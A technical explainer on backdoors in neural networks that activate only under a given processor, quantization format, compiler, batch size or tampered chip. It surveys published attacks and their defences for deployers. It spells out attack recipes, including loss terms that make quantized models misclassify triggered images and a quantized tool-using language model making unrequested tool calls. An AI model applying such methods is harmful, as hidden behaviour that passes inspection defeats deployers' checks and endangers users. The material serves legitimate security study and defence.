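# Neural-network backdoors triggered by hardware or number format

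## Why one model gives different results on different machines

A neural-network backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately adds to a model and that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger is usually something in the input, such as a sticker in a photograph, but it can also be the machine that runs the model. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture gets one label on one kind of graphics processor (GPU) and a different label on another, even though the model file and the picture are identical.

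Teams often download a classifier, test it on a development machine, find nothing wrong, and move it to the machine that will serve customers. If the model was honestly trained and the number format stays the same, the test result very nearly holds on the second machine. The small discrepancy comes from the way processors round numbers, and a dishonest trainer can exploit that rounding so that the test result no longer holds.

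### Logits, margins and ordinary backdoors

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose a road-sign classifier gives "stop" a logit of 9.1, "speed limit" 4.0, and every other class less. It predicts "stop" with a margin of 5.1, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. If both classes have a logit of 6.3 for another image, and no other class has a higher one, the margin is zero. That image lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. The boundary is a flat surface in the simplest classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and is curved and folded in a deep network. In both cases, crossing it changes the predicted class.

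An ordinary backdoor is triggered by the input. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which the attacker poisons the training data or the training process so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misclassifies those that carry the trigger. In a typical case, the attacker pastes a small coloured square onto a share of the training images, relabels those images "speed limit", and trains as usual. The model learns the original task and also learns to label images with the square "speed limit". Its accuracy on clean images barely drops, so testing it on images without the square does not reveal the backdoor. An inspector can still look for the square, because it has to appear in the poisoned data and later in the attacker's input, but a backdoor triggered by the processor needs no such pattern.

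### Rounding

Running a trained network consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products, often thousands of them for a single output value. Processors do this in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. The common format float32 has 32 bits for each number: one for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the fraction m. For ordinary values the number is

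x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23)

Counting the leading 1, which is not stored, a number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The available numbers are close together near zero and farther apart as they get larger. The gap between neighbours is about 0.00000012 just above 1 and 8 around 100,000,000. When the exact result of an operation falls between two available numbers, the processor by default rounds it to the nearest one, following IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

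Because this happens after every single operation, the order of the operations matters. In float32:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Float32 has no exact representation of 100,000,001, so in the first line the processor rounds the sum back to 100,000,000 and loses the 1 before the subtraction. The second line loses nothing. Unlike real-number addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c). Any chip that follows the standard will produce both answers, depending on how the operations are grouped.

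Neural networks seldom cancel numbers that severely, and the error is usually in the last few digits. Möller and colleagues computed the squared norm (the sum of the squares of all entries) of a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. The exact answer is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994, one float32 step below 1, and an Nvidia H100, from a later generation, returned 0.99999905, sixteen steps below. A little of the error comes from the input, since 0.01 has no exact binary form. For the matrix as stored, the A100's answer is the closest float32 value. Both GPUs ran the same few lines of code, but the results differed because the software picked a different kernel (the low-level program that carries out one operation on a given processor) for each GPU, and the two kernels grouped the partial sums differently.

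Sums can differ by much more than this. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) includes a sum that comes to 799.969 on a CPU and 794.618 on a GPU, a difference of about 0.67%.

### What changes the order or the precision

*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) explains that the common specification for linear algebra libraries defines the inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication but leaves the steps in between, including the order in which terms are added, to the implementer. Libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit the processor's fast memory, multiply the blocks and add up the results. The block size depends on the hardware, and it in effect determines how the terms are grouped in the sum.

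Two GPUs can also give different results when they execute the same matrix instruction on the same numbers, because their arithmetic units may differ. Modern GPUs contain special circuits for matrix multiplication, and Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out how Nvidia's behave by feeding them chosen numbers. These circuits follow the IEEE 754 standard only in 64-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit inputs, the V100 adds four products at once, the A100 eight and the H100 sixteen, and when the output is float32 they cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to nearest, the standard's default. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports such differences both between manufacturers and between generations from the same manufacturer.

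The choice of kernel can also differ between machines, because software often times several candidates on the spot and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran one such search on three Nvidia GPUs, an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search chose the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine shapes, because the leading candidates were so close in speed that measurement noise determined which one ranked first.

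A compiler, which turns a model into a fast program for one kind of hardware, rewrites the model's formulas. Chen and colleagues show a two-step model that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. The compiler merges the steps into 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but the computer rounds at different points when calculating them.

Batch size is the least obvious cause. Servers process several inputs together to save time, and the number of inputs in the batch changes the shape of the matrices, which often changes the kernel or how it divides the work into blocks. When Cooper and colleagues used Nvidia's standard library in float32, the last bits of the result for the first input changed at every batch size they tried above one, on both the A100 and the H100. One customer's result can therefore depend on how many other customers are sending requests at the same time.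 *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) documents changed labels in served text classifiers.

All these causes change how a processor computes a sum. The number format determines how large each rounding error can be. The precision and range figures below come from Khattak and Mikaitis, and the step sizes are calculated from those figures.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Step just above 1 | Largest value |
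|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| TF32 (19 bits) | 11 | 0.00098 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 8-bit float (E4M3) | 4 | 0.125 | 448 |
| 4-bit float (E2M1) | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

Bfloat16 keeps the range of float32 but gives up most of its precision, while float16 keeps more precision than bfloat16 but has a narrower range. TF32 is a format used inside Nvidia's matrix circuits. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program that nominally computes in float32 can run in TF32 without any notice unless someone turns TF32 off.

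Quantization goes further and usually replaces floating-point numbers with small integers. The 8-bit version has 256 levels to work with and the 4-bit version 16. A scale s sets the distance between levels, and a zero point z says which integer stands for zero. For 8 bits the rule is

q = clip(round(x / s) + z, −128, 127)

where "clip" replaces anything outside the range by its nearest end. The value that the network afterwards works with is s × (q − z). Within the range, the rounding error is at most half of s.

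Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, converted image pixels between 0 and 1 to 8-bit integers using a scale of s = 0.003922 and a zero point of z = −128. Dividing a pixel of 0.5 by s gives 127.49, which rounds to 127, and adding z gives q = −1. Converting q back gives 0.4981. Just above 0.5, one INT8 step spans about 66,000 float32 steps. With 4 bits over the same range, the step would grow to about 0.067.

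### How large the effects are

Quantization changes results by far the most. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared the 8-bit and float32 versions of three image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. The label changed on 27 of 1,000 images (2.7%) for a small network, 34 of 500 (6.8%) for ResNet50V2 and 40 of 500 (8.0%) for MobileNetV2. In the small network, the changes were mainly on images the float32 model was unsure about, with an average confidence of 0.42, compared with 0.83 over all the images.

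Cooper and colleagues measured how far the margin moves when one language model runs on two different Nvidia GPUs. A language model that always picks its highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word) is a classifier with the whole vocabulary as its classes, so the same quantities apply. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the median movement was 0.063. When the GPUs did the arithmetic in float32, it was 0.000018 between the A100 and the L40S and 0.000036 when one of the two was an H100. The format in which the GPUs compute therefore affects the size of the deviation far more than which two GPUs are used.

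The smallest differences are between float32 computations on two GPUs from the same maker, and between float32 models before and after compilation. Single matrix products differed across the A100, L40S and H100 by between 2.7 × 10^−7 and 4.9 × 10^−6 of the output's scale. Chen and colleagues tried three compilers on a CPU and a GPU and found maximum deviations between 10^−12 and 10^−6 in the model's output. No label changed among 100 random test inputs in any setting. These figures don't show that compilers cause larger differences than a change of GPU, even though compilers do more to the model. The ranges overlap, and one group measured single matrix multiplications while the other measured whole networks.

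Even small deviations can affect every output. On one ARM chip, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra changed only the set of kernels. All 1,000 float32 outputs of the small network changed, but on average 15 of the 23 fraction bits still agreed, and no labels changed. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs under both sets of kernels, because integer addition is exact in any order as long as nothing overflows. At least on these chips, quantization changes the results a lot once, but the quantized results then stay the same under either set of kernels. Some x86 processors are an exception because they have an instruction that clips intermediate sums, which makes the result depend on the order of addition.

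### Seventy-five platforms

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) studied these differences systematically in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. They ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with CPUs only and 11 with GPUs, on two commercial clouds and in their own laboratory, keeping the inputs and the software version (TensorFlow 2.5.0) fixed. They then grouped together the platforms whose final outputs agreed in every bit, and found up to 26 groups.

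On CPUs, the main cause was the width of the instructions that process several numbers at once. A processor that handles 512 bits at a time groups a sum differently from one that handles 256. Using more cores reduced the differences. Each core's share of the work became too small for the wide instructions, so processors that differed only in those instructions began to produce the same results. At 16 cores, all the Intel processors in the comparison except the two oldest generations gave the same output.

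On GPUs, the cause was the choice of algorithm for convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. Some of the available algorithms transform the data first and lose a little precision. TensorFlow chose among them by timing each one once, on random data, just before the first run. In one comparison, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 produced matching results for most of the network but differed over the last three convolutions. A single P100 ran the same input 33 times, each time in a new session, and used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. In all, 39 of 99 GPU outputs failed to repeat on the same machine.

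Despite that last figure, the evidence suggests that GPU deviations are regular enough to exploit. Once Schlögl and colleagues controlled for the causes they had found, every output repeated exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces the only true randomness in its experiments to a few kernels that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that batch-dependent deviations are correlated, unlike independent random noise. Schlögl and colleagues also ran one layer with its trained weights and then with random ones, and the platforms fell into the same groups each time. An attacker who knows the two machines can therefore expect their outputs to differ before choosing a model, but must measure the size and direction of the difference on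 a given input by experiment.

The study describes label changes on natural inputs as "rare" but does not give a rate, which would be useful to deployers. It also covers only convolutional networks and one version of one framework. However, its qualitative finding agrees with the ARM and compiler experiments and explains why so few people notice the differences between machines. Test-set accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, which rarely change.

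### When a deviation changes the label

Suppose class A leads class B by a margin g on the first machine. On the second machine, different rounding changes A's logit by a and B's logit by b. The lead is now g + a − b, so B overtakes A only if b − a is larger than g. If no logit changes by more than ε, every input with a margin above 2ε therefore keeps its label. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) comes to the same conclusion for a linear classifier, where the order of summation cannot change the labels of inputs far enough from the boundary.

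Cooper and colleagues checked this against measurements of 2.6 million token choices. The median margin was between 4 and 19 depending on the model, far larger than a deviation of 0.063 or 0.00002. About 1% of the choices had a margin below 0.1, and roughly one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. As the rule predicts, flips occurred where margins were small. At the first token on which two GPUs disagreed, the median margin was 0.125 in bfloat16 and between 0.000011 and 0.000074 in float32. Near a tie, the share of choices at risk shrinks in proportion to the deviation. Higher precision and kernels whose results don't depend on batch size therefore make accidental flips rarer, but a tenfold gain in precision reduces flips only tenfold.

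In effect, each machine has a slightly different decision boundary, and inputs that fall between two machines' boundaries get different labels. One way to cause a disagreement is to change an input so that it falls in that gap. The 2025 study of linear algebra libraries did this with unmodified models and six libraries, making small changes to images until two libraries gave conflicting labels. For an ImageNet classifier, the search worked on 27% to 44% of the starting images when both libraries ran on CPUs, and on all of them when one was Nvidia's GPU library.

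The other way is to move the boundary, and that is open to whoever trains the model. Training adjusts the weights until some chosen quantity becomes small, normally the error on the training examples. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues add the margin at one selected input to that quantity:

L = highest logit − second-highest logit

Pushing L towards zero moves the decision boundary up to the selected input. A second term keeps the original class ranked first there, and a third keeps the weights close to their old values so that the model treats other inputs as before. The margin at the selected input can then be as small as the rounding difference between two GPUs. The figures showing that labels seldom change all come from margins produced by ordinary training, so they do not apply to an input whose margin the trainer has set.

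## Who supplies the model, where it is checked and where it runs

A trainer who has set the margin at some input gains nothing until someone else runs the model. A deployer should therefore start by writing down a threat model, which covers who might attack, what that person can do and what they cannot do. Here the attacker supplies the model file, or alters it before the deployer receives it, and then has no further access. The processor, compiler and serving software have not been tampered with. The deployer checks the model in one configuration (a combination of file, number format, software and processor) and serves users in another.

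The attacker need not be the model's original author. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, consider both a contractor who trains a model to order and a stranger who uploads one to a public site. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, also count anyone who can overwrite the stored weights before the victim serves the model as a possible attacker. Even partial control of training can be enough. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, simulated federated learning, in which many participants train one model together, and found that a group of malicious participants could plant a backdoor that quantization activates. They also found that the attack's effects survived when they retrained only the last layer of a compromised model for a new task, so a team that builds its own classifier on top of a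 downloaded model is exposed too.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, list what the attacker cannot do after the download: reach the victim's systems, change the quantization process, decide when or how users quantize, or see their data. The list leaves open whether the attacker can use the finished service like any other customer, which matters a great deal for some attacks. The backdoor of Möller and colleagues works only on pictures chosen in advance, so somebody has to submit one of them to the deployed model, and a deployer should note who can submit pictures. Hong and colleagues also built models that become useless on nearly every input once quantized, without any further action by the attacker.

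Suppose a team downloads a road-sign classifier, tests it on a workstation and then uses it on a server that labels photographs from many vehicles. Its record of the two configurations might look like this:

| | Checked configuration | Deployed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | float32 | 8-bit integers |
| Software | training framework | compiled program |
| Batch size | 1 | 64 |
| Processor | workstation GPU | data-centre GPU |

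Every row in which the two columns differ is a possible trigger.

### The model as a function of input and machine

Textbooks write a trained model as f(x), a function of the input alone. Möller and colleagues write the logits for input x on hardware h as f(x; h), and the predicted label as F(x; h). Their h is a processor, but it can just as well stand for a whole configuration. Let d be the deployed configuration, S the set of inputs the attacker wants to control, t the wrong label the attacker wants, and F₀ the prediction of the unaltered model. The attacker then has two aims:

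F(x; d) = t for every x in S

F(x; h) = F₀(x; h) in every other case

S may contain a single photograph, every photograph with a certain sticker on it, or every input there is.

Chen and colleagues describe a backdoor that needs both a compiled model and a pattern in the input. Of the four combinations they count (clean or patterned input, before or after compilation), only patterned input to the compiled model gets the attacker's label. A tester who has the compiled model but doesn't know the pattern sees normal behaviour, and so does a tester who knows the pattern but tries it on the original model.

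Möller and colleagues point out that normal behaviour in the checked configuration also protects the attacker after an attack. Suppose the model labels a stop sign "speed limit" on the server, but labels the saved photograph "stop" when an engineer runs it again on the workstation. The engineer will probably suspect the camera, the network or the logging before suspecting the model.

### The gap between time of check and time of use

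Loose and colleagues describe this situation as a gap between time of check and time of use, a term from computer security. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe, an attacker swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement. The usual remedy is to confirm that the file used is the file checked, for instance by comparing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents) at both moments. This doesn't stop a backdoor triggered by the processor, because the file on the server is bit-for-bit identical to the one checked and only the hardware h has changed.

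Quantization does change the file, but the deployer makes that change after the inspection. Dardini and colleagues stress that quantization maps many models to one. On a grid with steps of 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two full-precision models can therefore become the same quantized model, and Dardini and colleagues prove that the two originals need not behave alike. So good behaviour before quantization doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

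Why not simply inspect the quantized model? Ma and colleagues give three reasons why users are likely to inspect the full-precision one:

- Most tools that search for backdoors expect float32 models. Some need gradients or internal values, which a user cannot readily compute from a file in the format of TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and small devices.
- An 8-bit model can be very slow on an ordinary PC. Theirs took about six seconds per image, or roughly 83 hours for 50,000 images.
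- One full-precision model may have many quantized versions, and the cost of inspection grows with each.

These are good reasons for not running an elaborate backdoor search on every version, but much weaker reasons for not running an ordinary test set. At six seconds per image, 1,000 test images take an hour and forty minutes on a PC, and small devices that support 8-bit arithmetic directly are not this slow. Ma and colleagues also assume a user with little expertise, since an expert could train a model from scratch. But experts download models too. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Capacity Overflow* that practitioners increasingly rely on other people's models because large vision models are prohibitively expensive to train.

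### What can activate the backdoor

The published attacks differ in what activates them, whether they also need an input trigger, and how much the attacker must know about the deployment.

| What activates the backdoor | Input trigger also needed? | Inputs affected | What the attacker must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, causing general failure (Hong and colleagues) | No | Nearly all | The bit widths the deployer may choose |
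| Quantization, causing selected errors (Hong and colleagues) | No | One class or one chosen picture | The bit widths the deployer may choose |
| Quantization of an image classifier (Hong and colleagues; Ma and colleagues) | Yes | Any picture with the trigger | The bit widths or the quantization toolkit |
| Quantization of a language model (Dardini and colleagues) | No | Any text on the targeted subject | The quantization method, or the common defaults |
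| Compilation (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Any input with the trigger | The compiler, or a similar one |
| Large batches (Zou and colleagues) | Yes | Any picture with the trigger | That the deployer uses large batches and keeps the supplied settings |
| Processor, image classifier (Möller and colleagues) | No | Pictures chosen in advance | The processors used for checking and for serving |
| Processor, language model (Loose and colleagues) | No | Any | The model the victim will deploy, and the platform it will run on |

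The attack of Zou and colleagues doesn't use rounding at all. Their classifiers are mixtures of experts, in which some layers consist of several small networks, the experts, and each expert accepts only a limited number of image patches per batch. Patches above the limit skip the expert. The attacker trains one layer to cancel the backdoor, and overflow in a large batch disables that layer. I have kept it in the table

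 because the deployer meets it in the same way, as a model that passes a small-batch check and fails under load. It also stretches the threat model a little, since the attacker supplies the default settings along with the weights. A deployer should therefore treat configuration files and model code as part of the supplied model.

The column on input triggers also needs care, because a finished model may not behave as the attacker designed it. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a language model that can call outside tools and has a backdoor designed to respond to a trigger phrase. In a 4-bit format, the model made an extra, unrequested tool call in all ten runs with the phrase and all ten without it, but it never did so in a 16-bit format. The runs used no random sampling, so ten runs are little more than one run repeated, but the contrast between formats is clear. The number format was the actual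 trigger, and testing the 4-bit model on ordinary requests would have exposed the backdoor.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The threat model requires a difference between the checked and the deployed configuration. Möller and colleagues give the example of developing on small devices and running production on powerful accelerators, but they don't give figures on how many teams work that way. The difference can be smaller than a team would notice. In some of their models, an Nvidia A100 and a virtual partition of the same type of GPU were different enough to activate the backdoor, so a purchasing record that lists "A100" for both machines doesn't rule out such a difference.

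There is better, though indirect, evidence that people quantize and compile downloaded models. Ma and colleagues report that TensorFlow Lite was on more than four billion mobile devices by 2020, and that many microcontrollers cannot do floating-point arithmetic, so quantization is often unavoidable on them. For language models, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked GGUF in *Mind the Gap*. GGUF is a family of quantized formats used by the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp, and they call it the most widely used method of quantizing a finished model. Chen and colleagues note that a model written in PyTorch, a common training framework, often must be compiled before it will run on a phone.

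This evidence shows how widely the tools have spread, but not how many users test a model before conversion and skip testing afterwards, as the attacker needs them to. Dardini and colleagues, who write about military uses, explicitly do not assume that every assurance process has this flaw. A deployer who downloads an already quantized file can test that file, so the tested and deployed models have the same number format, though they may still run on different processors.

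An outsider can often guess the deployed quantization settings, because the toolkits are public and have defaults, and 8-bit integers are the usual choice on small devices. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an insider, such as a vendor who knows the exact quantization method, from an outsider who can only aim at common defaults. An outsider can also train a single model to target several bit widths at once, as Hong and colleagues did.

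Processors are harder to guess, because the rounding depends on the kernel, the batch size and the software version as well as the chip. In the attack by Loose and colleagues, the attacker needs access to an instance of the target platform. For the cloud processors among their targets, renting one can be enough.

But an attacker who publishes a model and waits doesn't have to guess right about any particular deployer. If the guess is wrong, the user gets a working model and has no reason to complain. Loose and colleagues add that platforms are unevenly spread across countries and organizations, so an attacker could choose a platform to reach a certain group of users. Of the three assumptions, I find guessability the easiest to accept for number formats, and the hardest for an attack on one named company's GPUs by someone with no inside knowledge.

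### Attacks that need corrupted equipment

With other backdoors, a model also passes its tests and then fails on the machine where it is deployed, but these backdoors depend on equipment that someone has tampered with.

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, hid a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit, in a commercial accelerator design. The circuit replaced 30 parameters of a traffic-sign model, 0.069% of the total, as they streamed into the chip. The model then classified stop signs with a trigger pattern as right-of-way signs. The model file never changed, so a hash would have matched here too. But the attacker has to alter the chip during design or manufacture, usually before the target model exists, and later extract the model from a deployed device, work out the replacement parameters and load them into the chip. Warnecke and colleagues consider this feasible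 for nation-states and multinational corporations.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. At most three neurons are altered to respond unusually strongly to an input trigger. One hidden circuit on the chip monitors a few bits of those neurons' values, and another changes the logits. The model labels even triggered images correctly on unaltered hardware, but on the altered chip the attack succeeded every time on three standard image datasets. The attack requires a malicious chip manufacturer and targets custom chips for small devices, not commercial GPUs or CPUs.

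An attacker can also change the weights while they sit in memory. Rowhammer does this by reading certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, showed that flipping a single bit of a full-precision model is enough to create a backdoor. Flipping the right bit is difficult because few memory cells are vulnerable (*ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05%) and their locations differ from device to device. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, made the flips reproducible on an Intel machine whose CPU and built-in GPU share memory. Their attacker still had to run a program on the victim's machine, map the faults in its memory and pause the victim's software at two precise moments.

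A backdoor can also be inserted during compilation, as Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) did in *ImpNet*. This requires the attacker to control the compiler the victim uses. Chen and colleagues used official, unmodified compilers, and their attacker controls only the model.

A numerical trigger comes with the model file, so replacing the model with one from a trustworthy source removes it. A trojan in the chip remains after the model is replaced, and can affect even a model that the deployer trained in-house.

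### Known cases

Researchers carried out all the attacks in the table as demonstrations, building the compromised model and also playing the victim. On corrupted hardware, Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade chips but acknowledge no widespread reports of incidents involving AI accelerators. Few reported cases would be weak evidence of safety from numerical triggers, because the error disappears when an investigator repeats the input on a different machine.

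Chen and colleagues tested 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, including one with more than 220 million downloads. For each model, they searched for inputs with nearly tied logits, then removed unimportant features until they had a small pattern that changed the prediction after compilation. They found such patterns in 31 of the 100 models. Nobody is known to have planted them, and even ordinary training leaves some inputs close to a decision boundary. A label that changes between two configurations is therefore a reason to investigate the supplier's model, but it isn't proof of an attack.

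## Number format as the trigger

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid, and whoever trains the model can choose which side of a rounding threshold each weight falls on. On a grid with a spacing of 0.5, a weight of 0.24 rounds to 0 and a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.5, so a difference of 0.02 becomes a difference of 0.5.

A single weight like this rarely matters, but a network has millions. Suppose the road-sign classifier computes its "speed limit" logit from only ten weights, and a photograph of a stop sign gives each weight an input of 1. Suppose also that the "stop" logit for this photograph is 4 in both formats. The table compares a model in which all ten weights are 0.24 with one in which they are all 0.26.

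| All ten weights | "Speed limit" logit before rounding | "Speed limit" logit after rounding | Label after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 2.4 | 0 | stop |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 5 | speed limit |

Before rounding, both models answer "stop" and their logits differ by only 0.2. After rounding, they disagree about the label.

When quantization rounds weights to the nearest multiple of 0.5, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5. An attacker who has settled on a malicious quantized model can therefore still change the full-precision weights considerably without affecting it. Some attacks train both versions of the model at once. Others build the malicious quantized model first, then remove the malicious behavior from the full-precision one.

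### Training both versions at once

Rounding does little harm by accident. Hong and colleagues made 40 noisy copies of a trained image classifier, and quantization cost none of them more than 13% of accuracy. In 40 classifiers with an ordinary input-triggered backdoor, it changed the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points on average. To get a larger gap, they adapted quantization-aware training, a standard technique that simulates rounding during training so that the finished model tolerates it. Their version trains the rounded model to do something different from the original. For a backdoor that also needs an input trigger, training minimizes

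L = CE(f(x), y) + λ × Σ_b [α × CE(f(x′), y) + β × CE(Q_b(x′), t)]

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when a model gives a high probability to the stated label. f is the full-precision model, and Q_b is the same model rounded to b bits. x is an ordinary image with the correct label y, x′ is an image with the input trigger, and t is the attacker's label. The constants λ, α and β set how much each part counts.

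- The first term keeps the full-precision model accurate on ordinary images.
- The α term makes the full-precision model label triggered images correctly, which keeps the backdoor dormant.
- The β term makes the rounded model give triggered images the attacker's label, at every bit width b that the attacker wants to cover.

The training objective has no term for accuracy on ordinary images after rounding. Hong and colleagues relied on rounding to preserve that accuracy, and it mostly did on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their input trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. The table shows what share of the test images with the square each network assigned to the target class.

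| Network | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

One in ten CIFAR-10 images belongs to the target class, so rates of 9% and 11% are about what a network without a backdoor would score. The exception is VGG16, whose full-precision version retained a trace of the backdoor that rounding to 8 bits hardly changed. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, rounding to 8 bits raised VGG16's rate from 0.4% to 99.4%, so the attack's failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that VGG16 is immune.

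The backdoored 4-bit models were also more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than clean models rounded to 4 bits: 81.6% against 71.0% for VGG16, and 79.8% against 66.8% for MobileNetV2. This is probably because the backdoored models' training had included rounding. A team that chose between these 4-bit models by accuracy alone would pick the backdoored one.

### The converters that people use

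Hong and colleagues simulated quantization in their own training code, while Ma and colleagues attacked the converters in TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. Ma and colleagues found joint training too unstable, so they split the work into two steps. They first trained a network with an ordinary backdoor, active in both the full-precision and quantized formats. They then retrained the full-precision network until the input trigger no longer affected it, restricting the weights so that the quantized network kept the backdoor.

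The second step needs the quantized network's output repeatedly, so Ma and colleagues wrote an emulator that reproduced the 8-bit arithmetic in float32. With the emulator, an attacker doesn't need the target device, and one pass through the training data takes about two minutes instead of 83 hours.

Ma and colleagues tested VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50 on three datasets, one of them German traffic signs. The float32 models showed no backdoor, even on images with the input trigger. After conversion to 8 bits, the attack success rate was close to 100%, including for VGG16, on which the joint method had failed at that bit width. The attack also worked in three configurations of TensorFlow Lite and two of PyTorch Mobile. When they reported it to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit would not fix the problem, because the weakness comes from quantizing a finished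 model and is not specific to the toolkit's code.

### How small a change in the weights can be enough

An 8-bit grid is fine, and each weight moves very little. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, worked out how much total change it takes to flip a label. They measure the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all weights, written ‖Δθ‖. If an input has margin γ, its label can flip only when

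‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 × L)

where L says how strongly the logits for that input respond to changes in the weights. For one CIFAR-10 image and a ResNet18, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the smallest change that could possibly flip the label was 0.0032.

Rounding easily exceeds the minimum weight change needed to change a label. If a network has ten million weights and the grid spacing is only 0.001, the rounding errors add up to a ‖Δθ‖ of about 0.9, nearly 300 times the minimum. Models without a backdoor still keep most of their labels because the effects of their rounding errors on the logits largely cancel. The minimum assumes that every weight moves in exactly the most damaging direction, and an attacker trains the network so that its rounding errors come closer to that direction.

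The formula is therefore safe but conservative. Evans and Tanner tested it on a network trained to misbehave after pruning, which sets some weights to zero. At 10% pruning, the total change was below the threshold, so the label could not flip. The label flipped at 17%, when the change had reached 0.0914, about 29 times the theoretical minimum. A deployer could use the formula to certify a tiny change to a model, but an ordinary 8-bit conversion will usually change the model too much to be certified.

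Evans and Tanner also reproduced the quantization attack of Hong and colleagues on image classifiers. Their training objective adds the missing term, so it rewards accuracy on ordinary inputs both before and after compression. With the same objective, they built backdoors that appear when a user reduces the rank of the last layer's weight matrix from 10 to 8. On three CIFAR-10 networks, this reduction raised the attack's success rate from about 10% to between 96% and 98%. Deployers should therefore treat pruning or any other compression of a downloaded model as a possible trigger, as they would quantization.

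### When quantization alone is enough

The backdoors described so far need both quantization and an input trigger. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) includes both conditions in its definition of a quantization-conditioned backdoor, in which the quantized model labels ordinary inputs correctly and misclassifies only triggered ones. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) uses the same term for attacks in which quantization is the only trigger. The difference matters for testing, because running ordinary inputs through the quantized model can expose a backdoor that needs only quantization, but not one that also needs an input trigger.

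Hong and colleagues built three kinds of classifier that need no input trigger, each trained with a different objective for the quantized model. The crudest kind fails completely when quantized. A ResNet18 that scored 93.2% on CIFAR-10 in full precision scored 10.0%, chance level, at 8 bits. A team that checked the quantized model's accuracy would not deploy it.

Another version of the backdoor makes the model fail on one class. In full precision, a ResNet18 classified 98.9% of the target class's test images correctly. At 8 bits, it got all of them wrong but still scored 92.4% on the other nine classes, and its overall accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.2%. That drop is large enough to notice, but with 200 classes instead of ten, a class that failed completely would lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, so measuring accuracy separately for each class is more informative.

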